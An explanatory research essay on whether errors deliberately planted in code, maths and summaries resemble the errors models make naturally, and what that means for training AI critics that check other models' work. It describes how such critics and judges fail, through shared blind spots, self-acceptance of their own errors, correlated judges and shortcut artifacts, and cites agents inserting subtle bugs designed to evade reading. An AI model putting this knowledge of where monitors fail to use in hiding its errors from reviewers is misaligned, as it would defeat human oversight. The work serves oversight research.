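# Whether planted errors resemble the errors that models naturally make

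## Planted and natural errors, and why critics are trained on planted ones

An AI critic is a model that reads a piece of work and points out its faults. The work usually comes from another model, the generator, and may be a program, a mathematical solution or an ordinary answer to a question. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a common form of critic, which receives a question and an answer and writes a critique made up of comments, each on a quoted passage of the answer. A person can read the critique before grading the answer.

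A critic needs examples of faulty work to learn from, and researchers need work with known faults to measure how well the critic performs. They often meet both needs by inserting errors on purpose. If these planted errors differ from the ones models make on their own, a critic may become good at finding planted errors but still miss natural ones.

### Why human checkers need help

Companies train chat models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers like the ones they prefer. This works only as far as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the company built a critic because ChatGPT's remaining mistakes grew subtler as it became more accurate, and raters had more trouble spotting them.

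A separate problem is that there is too much code for people to review carefully. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's automatic code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) per day by October 2025.

People miss many errors even when they have time to look. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants a coding agent and six small Python tasks each. In two of the six tasks, the agent delivered code with a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, and in 34 of the 43 failures they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. More skilled programmers did better,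 with the seven advanced programmers fixing 57% and the six beginners 17%, though both groups were small. The researchers wrote the defects themselves, so even this evidence about human oversight rests on planted errors.

### One function, two bugs

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that returns the average value of a customer's orders since a given date, or 0 if there are none. The model writes a short function, and a contractor then edits its last line. The result looks like this:

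```python
def average_order(orders, since):
    recent = [o for o in orders if o.date >= since]
    total = sum(o.amount for o in recent)
    return total / len(orders)
```

The model's last line originally divided by `len(recent)`. The contractor changed `recent` to `orders`, so the function now divides by the number of orders the customer has ever placed, and the average comes out too low for anyone with older orders. This is a planted error, which is an error that a person, a rule or a model puts into a text, program or solution on purpose. The contractor also writes down where the error is and what it does. An error with this kind of record is called a reference bug, and a grader can use the record to check whether a critique caught it.

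The other bug was already in the code when the contractor started. The model left out the second half of the request, so the function divides by zero and crashes if the customer has no orders. This is a natural error, one that a model makes while trying to do the task correctly. Nobody has recorded it, and a critic that pointed it out but missed the wrong divisor would get no credit for catching the reference bug.

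The two bugs also interact. In the model's original version, every customer without recent orders caused a crash. After the edit, a customer who has only old orders gets 0 divided by a positive number, which is the right answer, so the contractor accidentally repaired part of the natural bug. This also happens outside invented examples. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes an experiment with 408 faulty versions of Pascal programs, each containing one planted error. Occasionally, the planted error corrected one that the human programmer had made.

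Intention separates planted errors from natural ones, but some methods are borderline. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane and colleagues (2025) told an agent to introduce bugs into existing software, which is planting. They also asked it to add new features and collected the bugs it introduced unintentionally. Those bugs are natural by the definition above, even though the researchers set up the task that led to them.

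### The case for planting

There are three ways to plant an error. People can insert it by hand, as contractors did for CriticGPT, the critic OpenAI presented in 2024. A mechanical rule can alter a program by swapping one operator for another or deleting a statement, and the altered program is called a mutant. Or a model can be told to rewrite correct work so that it contains a particular kind of error.

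Planted errors are useful mainly because they are known in advance. Software testers lacked such knowledge about real faults long before language models wrote code. In *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, Just and colleagues (2014) call the set of faults in a program "usually unknowable". Without knowing that set, no one can compute a critic's recall, the share of real errors that it catches. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, add that real programs with known faults were hard to find and often had too few of them for statistically significant results. Planting faults by rule produced many of them, and other researchers could repeat the procedure exactly.

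Researchers still use planted errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports a test in which the pooled findings of AI reviewers matched 56.7% of the errors that the model Claude Opus 4.6 had planted. To get a comparable figure for the natural errors in the same material, someone would first have to find them all.

People who judge critiques also agree more when the error is known. McAleese and colleagues asked pairs of contractors which of two critiques was better. The contractors often disagreed when the critiques were of poorly rated code taken directly from ChatGPT's training data. They agreed much more when the code contained an inserted bug and they had a description of it. They also agreed more on whether a critique mentioned the reference bug than on whether it was complete or contained petty complaints. Some of this benefit probably comes from the description rather than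 from planting the bug. A natural bug with a good description might work as well, but somebody would have to find the bug and describe it.

Most answers also contain little for a critic to find. McAleese and colleagues say only that many unmodified answers lack severe issues, but a chart in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, includes error rates for real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on. At least one major incorrect claim appeared in 4.8% of responses from gpt-5-thinking, compared with 11.6% for gpt-5-main and 20.6% for the older GPT-4o. At a rate of 4.8%, a team that wanted a thousand seriously flawed answers would have to check about 21,000 and recognise the flaws in them.

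But those figures concern factual claims in everyday chat. The scarcity argument looks weaker for long programming jobs. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by its coding agent, Codex, and that 46% of those comments led the author to change the code. Some comments are wrong and some bad code draws no comment, so these percentages can't be read as an error rate, but they suggest that natural errors in such work may not be rare.

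Planted errors are also cheap. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) produced about 50,000 bugs in real Python software for $1,360, or less than three cents each. The bugs were used to train agents that repair code, but bugs for training critics could be produced at the same price. Mechanical rules cost practically nothing per attempt, and asking a model to plant a bug in a function cost about 0.4 cents. A model can also label the errors it plants. *FormalRx* (2026), which concerns translating ordinary mathematics into a language that a computer can check, started with 17,000 correct translations. A model turned them into 70,000 faulty candidates and recorded the type, location and an explanation of each error. A compiler and a second model then removed the failed candidates, leaving 52,521.

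Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-at-Scale* that new real-world repair tasks appear only at the pace of real development, whereas planted bugs can be made on demand. They trained a model to plant bugs by showing it thousands of human bug fixes in reverse. After 200 attempts on the same file, 88% of its usable bugs were still distinct from one another.

### Four meanings of "resemble"

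A cheap supply of labelled errors is worth having only if the errors are the right ones. Whether they are is really four questions:

- Do planted and natural errors come in the same kinds, and with the same frequencies?
- Do they turn up in the same contexts, meaning the same sorts of task and the same places in the work?
- Are they equally hard to detect?
- Are they worth the same as training data?

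The invented function shows that an error can be of a realistic kind but appear in an unlikely context. Models do sometimes use the wrong variable, but a model that has just built a list called `recent` seems unlikely to divide by the length of a different list two lines later. It would more plausibly mix up two variables in a long function where several have similar names.

A planted fault can be the same kind as a real one in how its code looks or in how it behaves. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults* (Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues, 2023) compared planted faults with human programmers' faults from a curated collection of Java bugs. A planted fault counted as a match in behaviour if it made exactly the same tests fail as the real one. In one example, the real bug was a missing check for an empty value. A simple rule that replaced the check with "true" produced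 code that looked quite different but behaved identically. Across the collection, a conventional rule-based tool matched the behaviour of 65% of the real faults. A tool that had learned from hundreds of thousands of real bug fixes matched under 10%, although it also produced far fewer faults and so had fewer chances to match.

The type of an error doesn't determine how hard it is to find either. In the Pascal experiment, errors of the same type varied in difficulty. Trying to make planted errors realistic doesn't ensure that they are realistically difficult. Andrews and colleagues used seven small C programs in which ten people had planted faults by hand, making them as realistic as they could. Those faults seemed harder for test suites to detect than real human faults, while crude mutants were about as hard to detect as the real ones. However, all the real faults came from a single, much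 larger program, so hand-planted and real faults could only be compared across different programs. There is some reason to expect mutants to be too easy for AI reviewers, because a mutant changes one visible token, as Mahmud (2026) notes in *RTLReviewBench*, while a model's own bug sits in code that the model generated to look right.

Chen and colleagues measured the realism and difficulty of planted bugs separately. Three software engineers compared planted bugs with real ones from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of human bugs, and judged the planted bug more likely to occur in practice 61% of the time. By that measure, the planted bugs were at least as realistic as the real ones, but four coding agents repaired only 17% to 37% of them, compared with 70% to 97% of the real bugs. The gap is large, though the agents may have seen the public SWE-bench fixes during training, which would widen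 it. Repairing a bug is also a different task from noticing it.

The usefulness of planted errors for training doesn't always match how closely they resemble natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu and colleagues (2025) planted errors that covered 95% to 99% of their models' own mistakes, but training on them still failed to teach the models to correct themselves. Yang and colleagues trained repair agents on several kinds of bug and tested them on SWE-bench Verified. Agents trained on rule-made bugs solved 8.6% of the test tasks, compared with 9.2% for agents trained on real bugs, which were restored by undoing human fixes. That difference is well within the margin of error. Agents trained on bugs that a model had planted on request solved only 5.7%. Rule-made bugs, the crudest kind, were thus about as useful as real ones for training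 small repair agents, though critics might benefit from different examples.

### Known natural errors are a selected sample

All these comparisons need a set of natural errors, and such a set can include only errors that have been caught, for example by a rater, a failing test or a user who complained. Undetected errors are just as natural, but they are missing from every data set.

McAleese and colleagues' natural test set consisted of bugs that raters had flagged in ChatGPT's code, and they acknowledge that these bugs were "already caught by a person once". Trębacz and colleagues report the same limit. They measured their reviewer on issues that people had already identified, so the test could not show whether the reviewer's new findings were right.

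In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants failed to fix 43 defects, which the researchers could count only because they had planted them. Had the agent made the same mistakes on its own, there would have been little sign of them, because the checks passed and the participants were confident. The known errors would also have been a skewed sample. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in a billing task but only 8% of those in another task, called Conflicts. A collection of the defects they fixed would therefore contain about nine billing defects for every Conflicts defect, even if the agent made both equally often.

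Every way of gathering natural errors misses some, though which ones it misses depends on the method. These omissions distort comparisons with planted errors. Counts are skewed towards the kinds of error that the catcher recognises, and natural errors seem easier to catch than they are because the hardest are left out. McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were harder for people to catch than the natural bugs on record, but a person had already caught each of those natural bugs. We can't tell from their data how hard the uncaught natural bugs are relative to either group.

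## Theory: how a mismatch between training errors and real errors can mislead a critic

A critic that does well on planted errors can do badly on natural ones for at least four reasons. The planted errors may come in the wrong proportions. Faulty work may be much rarer in practice than in the test. The critic may have the same knowledge gaps as the generator. Or the critic may have learned to recognise signs of editing instead of errors. These problems have different remedies, and making the planted errors look realistic solves only some of them.

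### Different frequencies

The simplest mismatch is in the error distribution, meaning how often each kind of error occurs. Here is an invented example with three kinds of bug, and the share of each kind that a certain critic catches:

| Kind of bug | Share of planted bugs | Share of natural bugs | Critic's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable | 60% | 30% | 90% |
| Missing case | 10% | 40% | 50% |
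| Wrong library call | 30% | 30% | 80% |

A common measure of the gap between two such lists is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Here the differences are 30, 30 and 0 percentage points, so the distance is 30%. This means 30% of the planted bugs would have to change kind for the two columns to match.

The critic's overall recall is 83% on the planted bugs and 71% on the natural ones, even though its recall on each kind of bug is the same in both sets. Anyone who knows the natural frequencies can fix this fairly easily by planting bugs in those proportions or weighting the test results to match. The gap in overall recall also can't exceed the distance multiplied by the difference between the critic's recall on its best and worst kinds. Here that limit is 30% of 40 points, or 12 points, which equals the actual gap.

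The distance depends on how we sort the bugs. If we merge wrong variables and missing cases into "logic errors", both columns become 70% and 30%, so the distance falls to zero. We could instead keep the original three kinds and split the library calls in two. If all the planted ones pass arguments in the wrong order and all the natural ones call functions that don't exist, the distance rises to 60%. Splitting categories can only increase the distance or leave it unchanged, and merging them does the reverse. If every distinct bug had its own category, almost any two collections would be nearly 100% apart.

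Small samples also add to the distance by chance. Two random samples of 100 bugs from the natural column would differ by about 8% on average.

### A measure that needs no categories

The classifier two-sample test does not require a researcher to choose categories. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes it as a general way to check whether two samples come from the same distribution. To compare planted and natural errors, a researcher would take equal numbers of each, label them by origin, shuffle them and set some aside. The researcher would then train a classifier on the rest to tell planted errors from natural ones, and measure its accuracy on the examples set aside.

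If the two groups have the same distribution, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy should be close to 50%. The variance of its accuracy under guessing is 1/(4n) for n held-out examples. With 400 examples, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 60% would be very strong evidence of a difference.

The best possible classifier for telling planted bugs from natural ones is right with a probability of one half plus half the total variation distance between the two. In the invented table, a classifier that saw only the kind of bug would guess "planted" for wrong variables and "natural" for missing cases, and would be right 65% of the time. A classifier trained on real data is rarely the best possible, so its accuracy gives a lower bound on the distance, apart from sampling error.

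If a classifier's accuracy at telling planted errors from natural ones is near 50%, that doesn't prove the two sets match. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that simple classifiers miss complicated patterns, while flexible ones need more training data, which leaves fewer examples for the test. High accuracy can also mislead, because if the planted bugs came from web applications and the natural ones from data analysis scripts, a classifier could get nearly everything right by recognising the subject. It helps to use the same tasks for both groups, and to read the examples the classifier sorted most confidently to see which features it used.

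### Different base rates

Even perfectly realistic planted errors can make a critic's precision look too high if they are more common in the test than in real use. In a test with 500 faulty and 500 sound programs, a hypothetical detector with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would raise 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so its precision would be 90%. If only 10 of 1,000 programs were faulty, it would raise 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and its precision would be about 8%. Its recall and false-alarm rate are the same in both cases, but precision falls because sound programs far outnumber faulty ones in the second.

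In general, if a share b of the work is faulty, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) provides a real case. It tested automatic citation checkers on a collection in which 54% of the entries were faulty, most of them because the researchers had altered real references or invented new ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of the faulty entries and flagged 5.0% of the sound ones. At those rates, its precision, the share of flagged entries that are faulty, is about 92% on this collection. If only 2% of entries were faulty, which the researchers consider realistic for a conference, its precision would be about 16%, and that was the best result among the independent checkers. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91.1% of the faulty entries but also flagged 70.2% of the sound ones, so at the realistic rate fewer than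 one in 35 of the entries it flagged would be faulty.

The base rate of errors in training also matters. Suppose a critic trained on programs, half of them faulty, gives a new program a 90% chance of containing an error, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one program in 100 is faulty in real use, the same evidence supports odds of 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8%. An operator who knows the real base rate can correct for this by raising the score needed to trigger an alarm, but the critic will then miss more errors.

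### Shared blind spots

The location of errors can matter more than their type. Planted errors can appear anywhere, while a model's own errors tend to occur where its knowledge fails.

In a hypothetical example, a solution has 100 steps, and the generator knows how to do 95 of them but gets the other five wrong. The critic is a copy of the generator. If a contractor takes a correct solution and corrupts a random step, the critic has a 95% chance of knowing how that step should go, so it catches about 95% of the planted errors. It catches almost none of the natural errors, because it would have made the same ones. This gap would remain even if the planted errors matched the natural ones perfectly in type.

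The example makes two assumptions that are not quite true. The first is that the generator never slips on a step it knows. If half of the natural errors were slips, the critic could catch about half of all the natural errors. The second is that checking a step takes the same knowledge as doing it. People can check the solution of an equation by substituting it back in, even if they couldn't have derived it.

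Experiments show a weaker version of this effect. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six fairly small models answer medical questions about images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had produced them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each generator's errors were. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. A judge that accepts half of the comparable errors from other models would therefore accept roughly 70% to 90% of its own. When the models solved the problems again without seeing the wrong answer, they repeated it or gave a compatible one in 79% of cases, so being shown the answer doesn't fully explain why they accepted it.

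A model's own errors are not always the hardest for it to catch, though. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check difficult mathematics, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had more trouble catching errors in its own solutions than in other models' solutions. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to catch in general. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models, caught its own errors more easily than those of the two stronger models.

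The pattern is clearer across the 37 models and nine sets of problems that Lu, Teehan and colleagues studied in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025). They calculated how much more accurate a model would become if it kept producing answers until a verifier accepted one. The gain was smallest when models checked themselves and largest when the verifier came from a different model family. Better problem solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

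Using a different model as the critic helps less if it shares the generator's gaps. In the invented example, a critic with five unrelated gaps would probably catch almost all of the generator's natural errors. If it shared three of the five gaps, it would catch only 40% of them. Real models share many gaps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

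Adding more critics has the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. At that correlation, the ten judges supplied only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

### Supplied mistakes and a model's own mistakes

Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert, offers another reason to train on a model's own mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a learner that makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that the expert met. When the learner acts on its own for T steps, it can make up to T² × ε mistakes on average, compared with T × ε if its error rate stayed at ε. With a 1% error rate and 20 steps, that is up to 4 mistakes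 instead of 0.2.

The extra mistakes come from situations that were missing from the training data. A program that learns to steer from a good driver sees only views from a correctly positioned car during training. Once it drifts towards the edge of the road, the views are new to it, and it makes further mistakes.

DAgger, Ross and colleagues' solution, lets the learner act, records the situations it gets into, and has the expert supply the right action for each one. The learner trains on the old and new data together, and the process repeats. The number of mistakes can then grow in proportion to T instead of T² if the expert could recover quickly from a wrong move.

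This applies most directly to a model that has to notice and correct its own errors while it is still writing. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* studied that setting. Models trained on planted errors usually recognised far fewer of their own errors than of the planted ones, even though the two sets matched closely. A separate critic that reads finished work doesn't influence the text it reads, so the T² result doesn't carry over to it, but it still faces a change of circumstances between training and use.

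Suppose a step in a solution correctly gives 14, and the following steps use that number. Someone then changes the 14 to 16 and leaves the rest alone. A critic can find this planted error by noticing that the next step still uses 14. If the generator itself had arrived at 16, it would normally have used 16 in the remaining steps, leaving no contradiction to notice. A more careful method would plant the error and then let the generator continue from there.

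On-policy errors, sampled from the model being trained or tested or from a close sibling, automatically have the right context. They also focus training where the model needs it. In the example with 100 steps, 95% of randomly planted errors concern steps that the critic can already check, while all of the natural errors concern the five that it can't. But DAgger relies on an expert to label every new batch. For a critic, this means that somebody has to find the natural errors, which is the work that planting was supposed to avoid. The labels may also go out of date when the generator changes.

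### Shortcuts

A critic can also do well in training without learning anything about errors. In a hypothetical training set, half of the 1,000 programs contain a planted bug. The model that planted the bugs also tidied the spacing on the lines it edited, so unusually tidy lines appear in 90% of the edited programs and 2% of the others. A critic that flags every program with such a line has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. On programs with natural bugs, which the model hasn't edited, its recall would be about 2%, the same as its false-alarm rate. The programs it flagged would then be no more likely to contain a bug than the ones it didn't.

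A new test set made by the same method wouldn't expose the problem, because it would contain the tidy lines too. Some traces are much more obvious than spacing. When Wu and colleagues asked models to plant errors in worked solutions, the models often stated in the text that they were making a mistake.

Requiring an explanation of each bug helps, because the critic can't learn what is wrong with a line from tidy spacing. But it can still use the spacing to find the line, which may be most of the difficulty in a long program. A better precaution is to have the same model make harmless edits to correct programs, so that the trace appears in both the correct and the buggy code. Researchers can also test directly for such traces, which are generally called artifacts.

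### A bound from learning theory

Learning theorists call this general problem domain adaptation: a system trains on examples from one distribution, the source, and then has to work on another, the target. For a critic, the source is a set of planted errors together with the sound work mixed in among them, and the target is the work it will actually review. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse the results can get. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is:

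ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the critic, treated as something that gives each piece of work a verdict of "faulty" or "sound". The other terms are as follows:

- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of wrong verdicts on the source and on the target.
- d(S, T) measures how different the two collections look to critics of this type. Take any two critics that the training method could produce, and compare how often they disagree on the source with how often they disagree on the target. The largest such difference, doubled, is d.
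- λ is the error of the best compromise: the source error plus the target error of the single critic for which that sum is smallest.

As a made-up example, if a critic is wrong on 5% of the source, half of d is 30% and λ is 4%, then it is wrong on at most 39% of the target. This bound is a worst case, so the critic could do much better. The bound may be useless for very flexible models, because a large language model can probably find some difference between almost any two collections, which could push the bound towards 100% or beyond.

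Ben-David and colleagues tested the bound's predictions on classifiers that decide whether a product review is positive or negative, though they noted that they had far too little data to calculate meaningful numerical limits. They estimated the distance between two types of product by training a classifier to tell reviews of one from reviews of the other, which is essentially the two-sample test described above. As predicted, the review classifiers made more errors when the products they were trained on were further from the products they were tested on.

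λ is a difficult term because nobody can estimate it without labelled examples from the target. Ben-David and colleagues could ignore it for product reviews, since people praise different products in similar words, but it could be large for critics. If the training examples labelled "sound" are unedited model answers, some contain natural errors that nobody noticed. Training then rewards the critic for accepting the errors it is supposed to find, and no critic can match both these labels and the correct ones.

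A small distance can't make up for a large λ. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which source points, all labelled 0, alternate with target points, all labelled 1, at tiny intervals along a line. The two sets look almost identical to the simple classifiers in the example, yet the classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on nearly every target point. The paper also casts doubt on reweighting, the remedy for different frequencies, by describing two tasks that look the same from the available data. In one task, reweighting the source to resemble the target turns complete failure into success, but in the other it does the reverse. For critics, reweighting by type of error is safe only if the planted and natural errors within each type are equally hard to catch.

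The bound also counts every wrong verdict equally. If one program in 100 is faulty, a critic that never flags a fault is wrong only 1% of the time. So even a very low bound on overall error doesn't rule out a recall of zero.

Ben-David and colleagues also asked how to combine plentiful source data with a few labelled target examples. Source data should generally get less weight as target data grows, and beyond a certain point using it does more harm than good. For simple classifiers with settings close to those in their review experiments, they put that point at about 3,130 target examples. That number doesn't apply to language models, but the principle might, in which case planted errors could supplement a few hundred natural ones well but a large collection poorly.

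### The case for unrealistic errors

The mismatch arguably matters little if planted errors teach a critic general checking habits. A critic that recalculates every step, or tries every function on an empty list, will find a bug whether it was planted or arose naturally. In that case, λ in the bound is small because one critic can do well on both sets of errors, and training happens to find that critic even though the sets look very different. The SWE-smith experiments, in which crude rule-made bugs trained small repair agents about as well as real ones, fit this view.

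A better checking procedure can catch even some errors that come from shared blind spots. Jin and colleagues took answers that a model had accepted and had the same model solve the problem again. Where the two answers differed, they turned the disagreement into a narrow question about the image, which a fresh copy of the model answered without seeing either answer. This procedure withdrew 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the correct ones. The model had gained no new medical knowledge, so the improvement must have come from how it checked. But about three quarters of the wrong acceptances remained, and the researchers changed the model's instructions, not its training.

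The argument seems strongest for errors a critic can find by working through the material it is given, such as a wrong sum or an unhandled case. It is weaker when the critic needs a fact it doesn't have, for example whether a library function exists. It also assumes that training produces the general habit rather than a shortcut. If every planted error contradicts the next line, a critic only has to learn to look for contradictions.

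To test whether a critic has learned to check for errors or just to recognize planted ones, researchers can leave one kind of error out of training. The critic should get better at finding that kind only if it has learned to check. This test would not reveal blind spots that the critic shares with the generator unless it included the generator's own mistakes.

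## Counts of error types in planted and natural sets

A simple way to compare planted and natural errors is to sort both into the same categories and count them. Researchers have done this for news summaries, student programs and bugs in real software. The mix of error types usually differed between the two sets, and the rules or instructions used to plant the errors mostly determined the planted mix.

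### News summaries

Goyal and Durrett (2021) studied models that summarise news articles in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*. The models are very old by current standards, but the study is unusually complete because it counted both planted and natural errors and tested whether detectors trained on the planted ones could find the natural ones.

Goyal and Durrett sorted errors by the part of the sentence that was wrong. Entity errors concern names, numbers and dates, event errors concern who did what, and noun-phrase errors concern other descriptions. A fourth category covers garbled or ungrammatical text. Errors in the first three categories are intrinsic if they misuse information from the article and extrinsic if they add information that the article doesn't contain. In one example, the article quotes a lawyer called Paul Anastassiou and mentions the network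 operator Telstra. A summary that refers to "Paul Telstra" has an intrinsic entity error, while one that reports a press conference the article never mentions has an extrinsic event error.

The study compared two sets of artificial errors. In the rule-based set, a program swapped names, numbers or pronouns, negated sentences, or added noise such as a repeated word. In the paraphrase set, a model reworded a correct summary, and the study used its tenth-best output because low-ranked outputs tend to contain more mistakes. The paraphrase errors are closer to natural ones because the model made them while generating a paraphrase that was meant to be correct.

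The types and frequency of natural errors depended heavily on the source of the articles. On XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, 60% of the errors made by the model BART introduced content absent from the article, and the other 40% were intrinsic. On CNN/Daily Mail, where summaries stay closer to the article's wording, only 14% of the summaries contained errors. Most of these errors were intrinsic event errors that arose when a model shortened or merged sentences. For example, one summary described two boys as being in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there.

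Neither artificial set had a similar mix of error types. For example, nearly all the intrinsic event errors in the rule-based set were pronoun swaps.

Goyal and Durrett then trained three designs of detector on each set. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three designs, on a scale where guessing scores 50%:

| Training data | New errors from the same method | Real CNN/Daily Mail summaries | Real XSum summaries |
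|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based errors | 94–96% | 72–77% | 51–54% |
| Paraphrase errors | 91–98% | 64–72% | 52–54% |
| 2,000 real XSum summaries, labelled by people | not applicable | 56% at best | 66–79% |

The detectors had learned their training sets almost perfectly, but on real XSum summaries they were barely better than guessing. Training on the more realistic paraphrase errors didn't help. Training on 2,000 labelled summaries worked much better than training on 40,000 or more artificial examples, but only on the same kind of article. On CNN/Daily Mail, the detector trained on natural XSum errors did worse than the ones trained on artificial errors. To be good training data, natural errors therefore also have to come from the task the detector will be used on.

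A detector trained on the errors of other XSum summarisers did about as well on a new summariser as a detector that was also trained on some of the new summariser's errors. In this case, the task and its training data seem to have shaped the errors more than the choice of model did.

The difference in error types may not fully explain the failure on XSum. Both methods treated the original human summaries as correct, but Goyal and Durrett cite an earlier estimate that 75% of those in XSum contain unsupported or false content. The detectors were therefore learning to accept invented content, which a better mix of planted errors would not have fixed.

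### Asking a model for typical bugs

A model that plants errors might choose a more natural mix than fixed rules would. MacNeil, Rogalska and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-4 in *Synthetic Students*, using students' programming mistakes as the natural errors. An earlier study had counted 18 kinds of mistake across 37 million student attempts to compile Java programs. MacNeil and colleagues asked GPT-4 to plant bugs in five Java programs and varied how much they told it about the students. GPT-4 produced 125 programs for each version of the request.

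The last column below is the total variation distance between GPT-4's mix and the students' mix, calculated from the published frequencies:

| Information given to GPT-4 | Bugs outside the 18 student types | Distance from the students' mix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 77% |
| The student types | 6.4% | 38% |
| The types and their frequencies | 9.6% | 28% |

Without guidance, GPT-4's bugs looked very different from the students' mistakes. But the 68.8% figure overstates the difference, because 18.4% of the unguided bugs were off-by-one errors, such as starting a loop at 1 instead of 0, and the list of 18 types doesn't include them. Students do make these errors, and MacNeil and colleagues based a second experiment entirely on off-by-one errors by 900 students.

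After GPT-4 received the frequencies of the students' errors, the study found no statistically significant difference between its mix of errors and theirs. The published result only makes sense if the test compared three broad groups, presumably syntax errors, type errors and other semantic errors. Within those groups, large differences remained. Mismatched parentheses made up 33.1% of the students' errors but 17.6% of GPT-4's, while a stray semicolon after a condition or loop made up 2.1% of the students' and 8.0% of GPT-4's. The overall distance between the two mixes was still 28%, and chance alone would produce only about 10% in a sample this size, so the mismatch is probably real. But supplying the frequencies removed most of the original gap.

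Counts of student mistakes already existed, but a team building a critic for a new model would have to count that model's errors first.

### Deliberate and accidental bugs in real software

*BugPilot* offers a more relevant comparison for code critics, because its natural errors include ones made by a model. The researchers compared five sets of bugs:

- **SWE-bench Verified** contains human bugs from real projects.
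- **R2E-Gym** contains bugs restored by undoing human edits.
- **SWE-smith** is the large, mostly planted set built by Yang and colleagues.
- **BugInstruct** contains bugs that an agent inserted on request.
- **FeatAdd** contains bugs that the same agent caused by accident while adding a feature.

For the last two sets, the researchers gave an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 access to 128 Python projects. For BugInstruct, they asked the agent for a subtle bug that would break an existing test but that nobody could reliably find by reading the code. For FeatAdd, they asked it to choose and build a new feature, with related changes in at least two files, without breaking anything. They then ran the project's tests. If a test failed, they kept the code as a bug and had a model write a bug report. If everything passed, they asked the agent to keep changing the code until tests failed.

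This last step makes the accidental bugs less natural than they first appear. An agent would ordinarily try to fix a failing test, but here the failure ended the job. The procedure also discards every bug that the tests miss, and a critic would be most useful for catching those. Some of the results are arguably not bugs. In one case, the agent added a new category to a library that generates fake data, and a test failed because it expected the old list of categories. In another, a test failed with a message congratulating the developer on improving a colour contrast.

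The researchers had a model summarise the bugs from all the sets, derive ten categories from the summaries, and assign each bug to one. SWE-smith leaned heavily towards faulty logic and conditions. Most BugInstruct bugs fell into two categories: poorly tracked or outdated internal state, and mistakes in copying or sharing data. FeatAdd's bugs were the most evenly spread across categories, in proportions close to those of the two human sets.

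The prompts explain much of this. All five kinds of bug suggested in the BugInstruct prompt involve altered state or shared data, so those categories unsurprisingly dominate. Yang and colleagues asked for a "logical bug" and suggested, among other things, changing conditions and loop boundaries. Many of their mechanical rules also alter conditions, loops or operators. The counts show that these instructions produced lopsided sets, but they don't show that deliberate planting always does. MacNeil and colleagues, for example, asked for a broader mix.

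Some of the bugs in SWE-smith were not planted. About 8% arose when a model was asked to rewrite a function from its description, with no request for a bug, and another 5% are restored human bugs. Rewrites broke at least one test in 35% of attempts when the prompt didn't ask for a bug, compared with 56% when it did.

FeatAdd resembles the human sets by type, but it differs greatly from them in size. The solve rates below all come from agents using the same supporting software:

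| Set | Average patch, in tokens | Files changed | Solved by Claude Sonnet 4 | Solved by GPT-5 | Solved by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 394 | 1.2 | 66.9% | 65.7% | 29.3% |
| R2E-Gym | 353 | 2.6 | 63.5% | 68.7% | 32.8% |
| SWE-smith | 598 | 1.2 | 65.9% | 77.5% | 29.4% |
| BugInstruct | 435 | 1.3 | 54.6% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
| FeatAdd | 4,376 | 4.2 | 41.4% | 53.4% | 18.5% |

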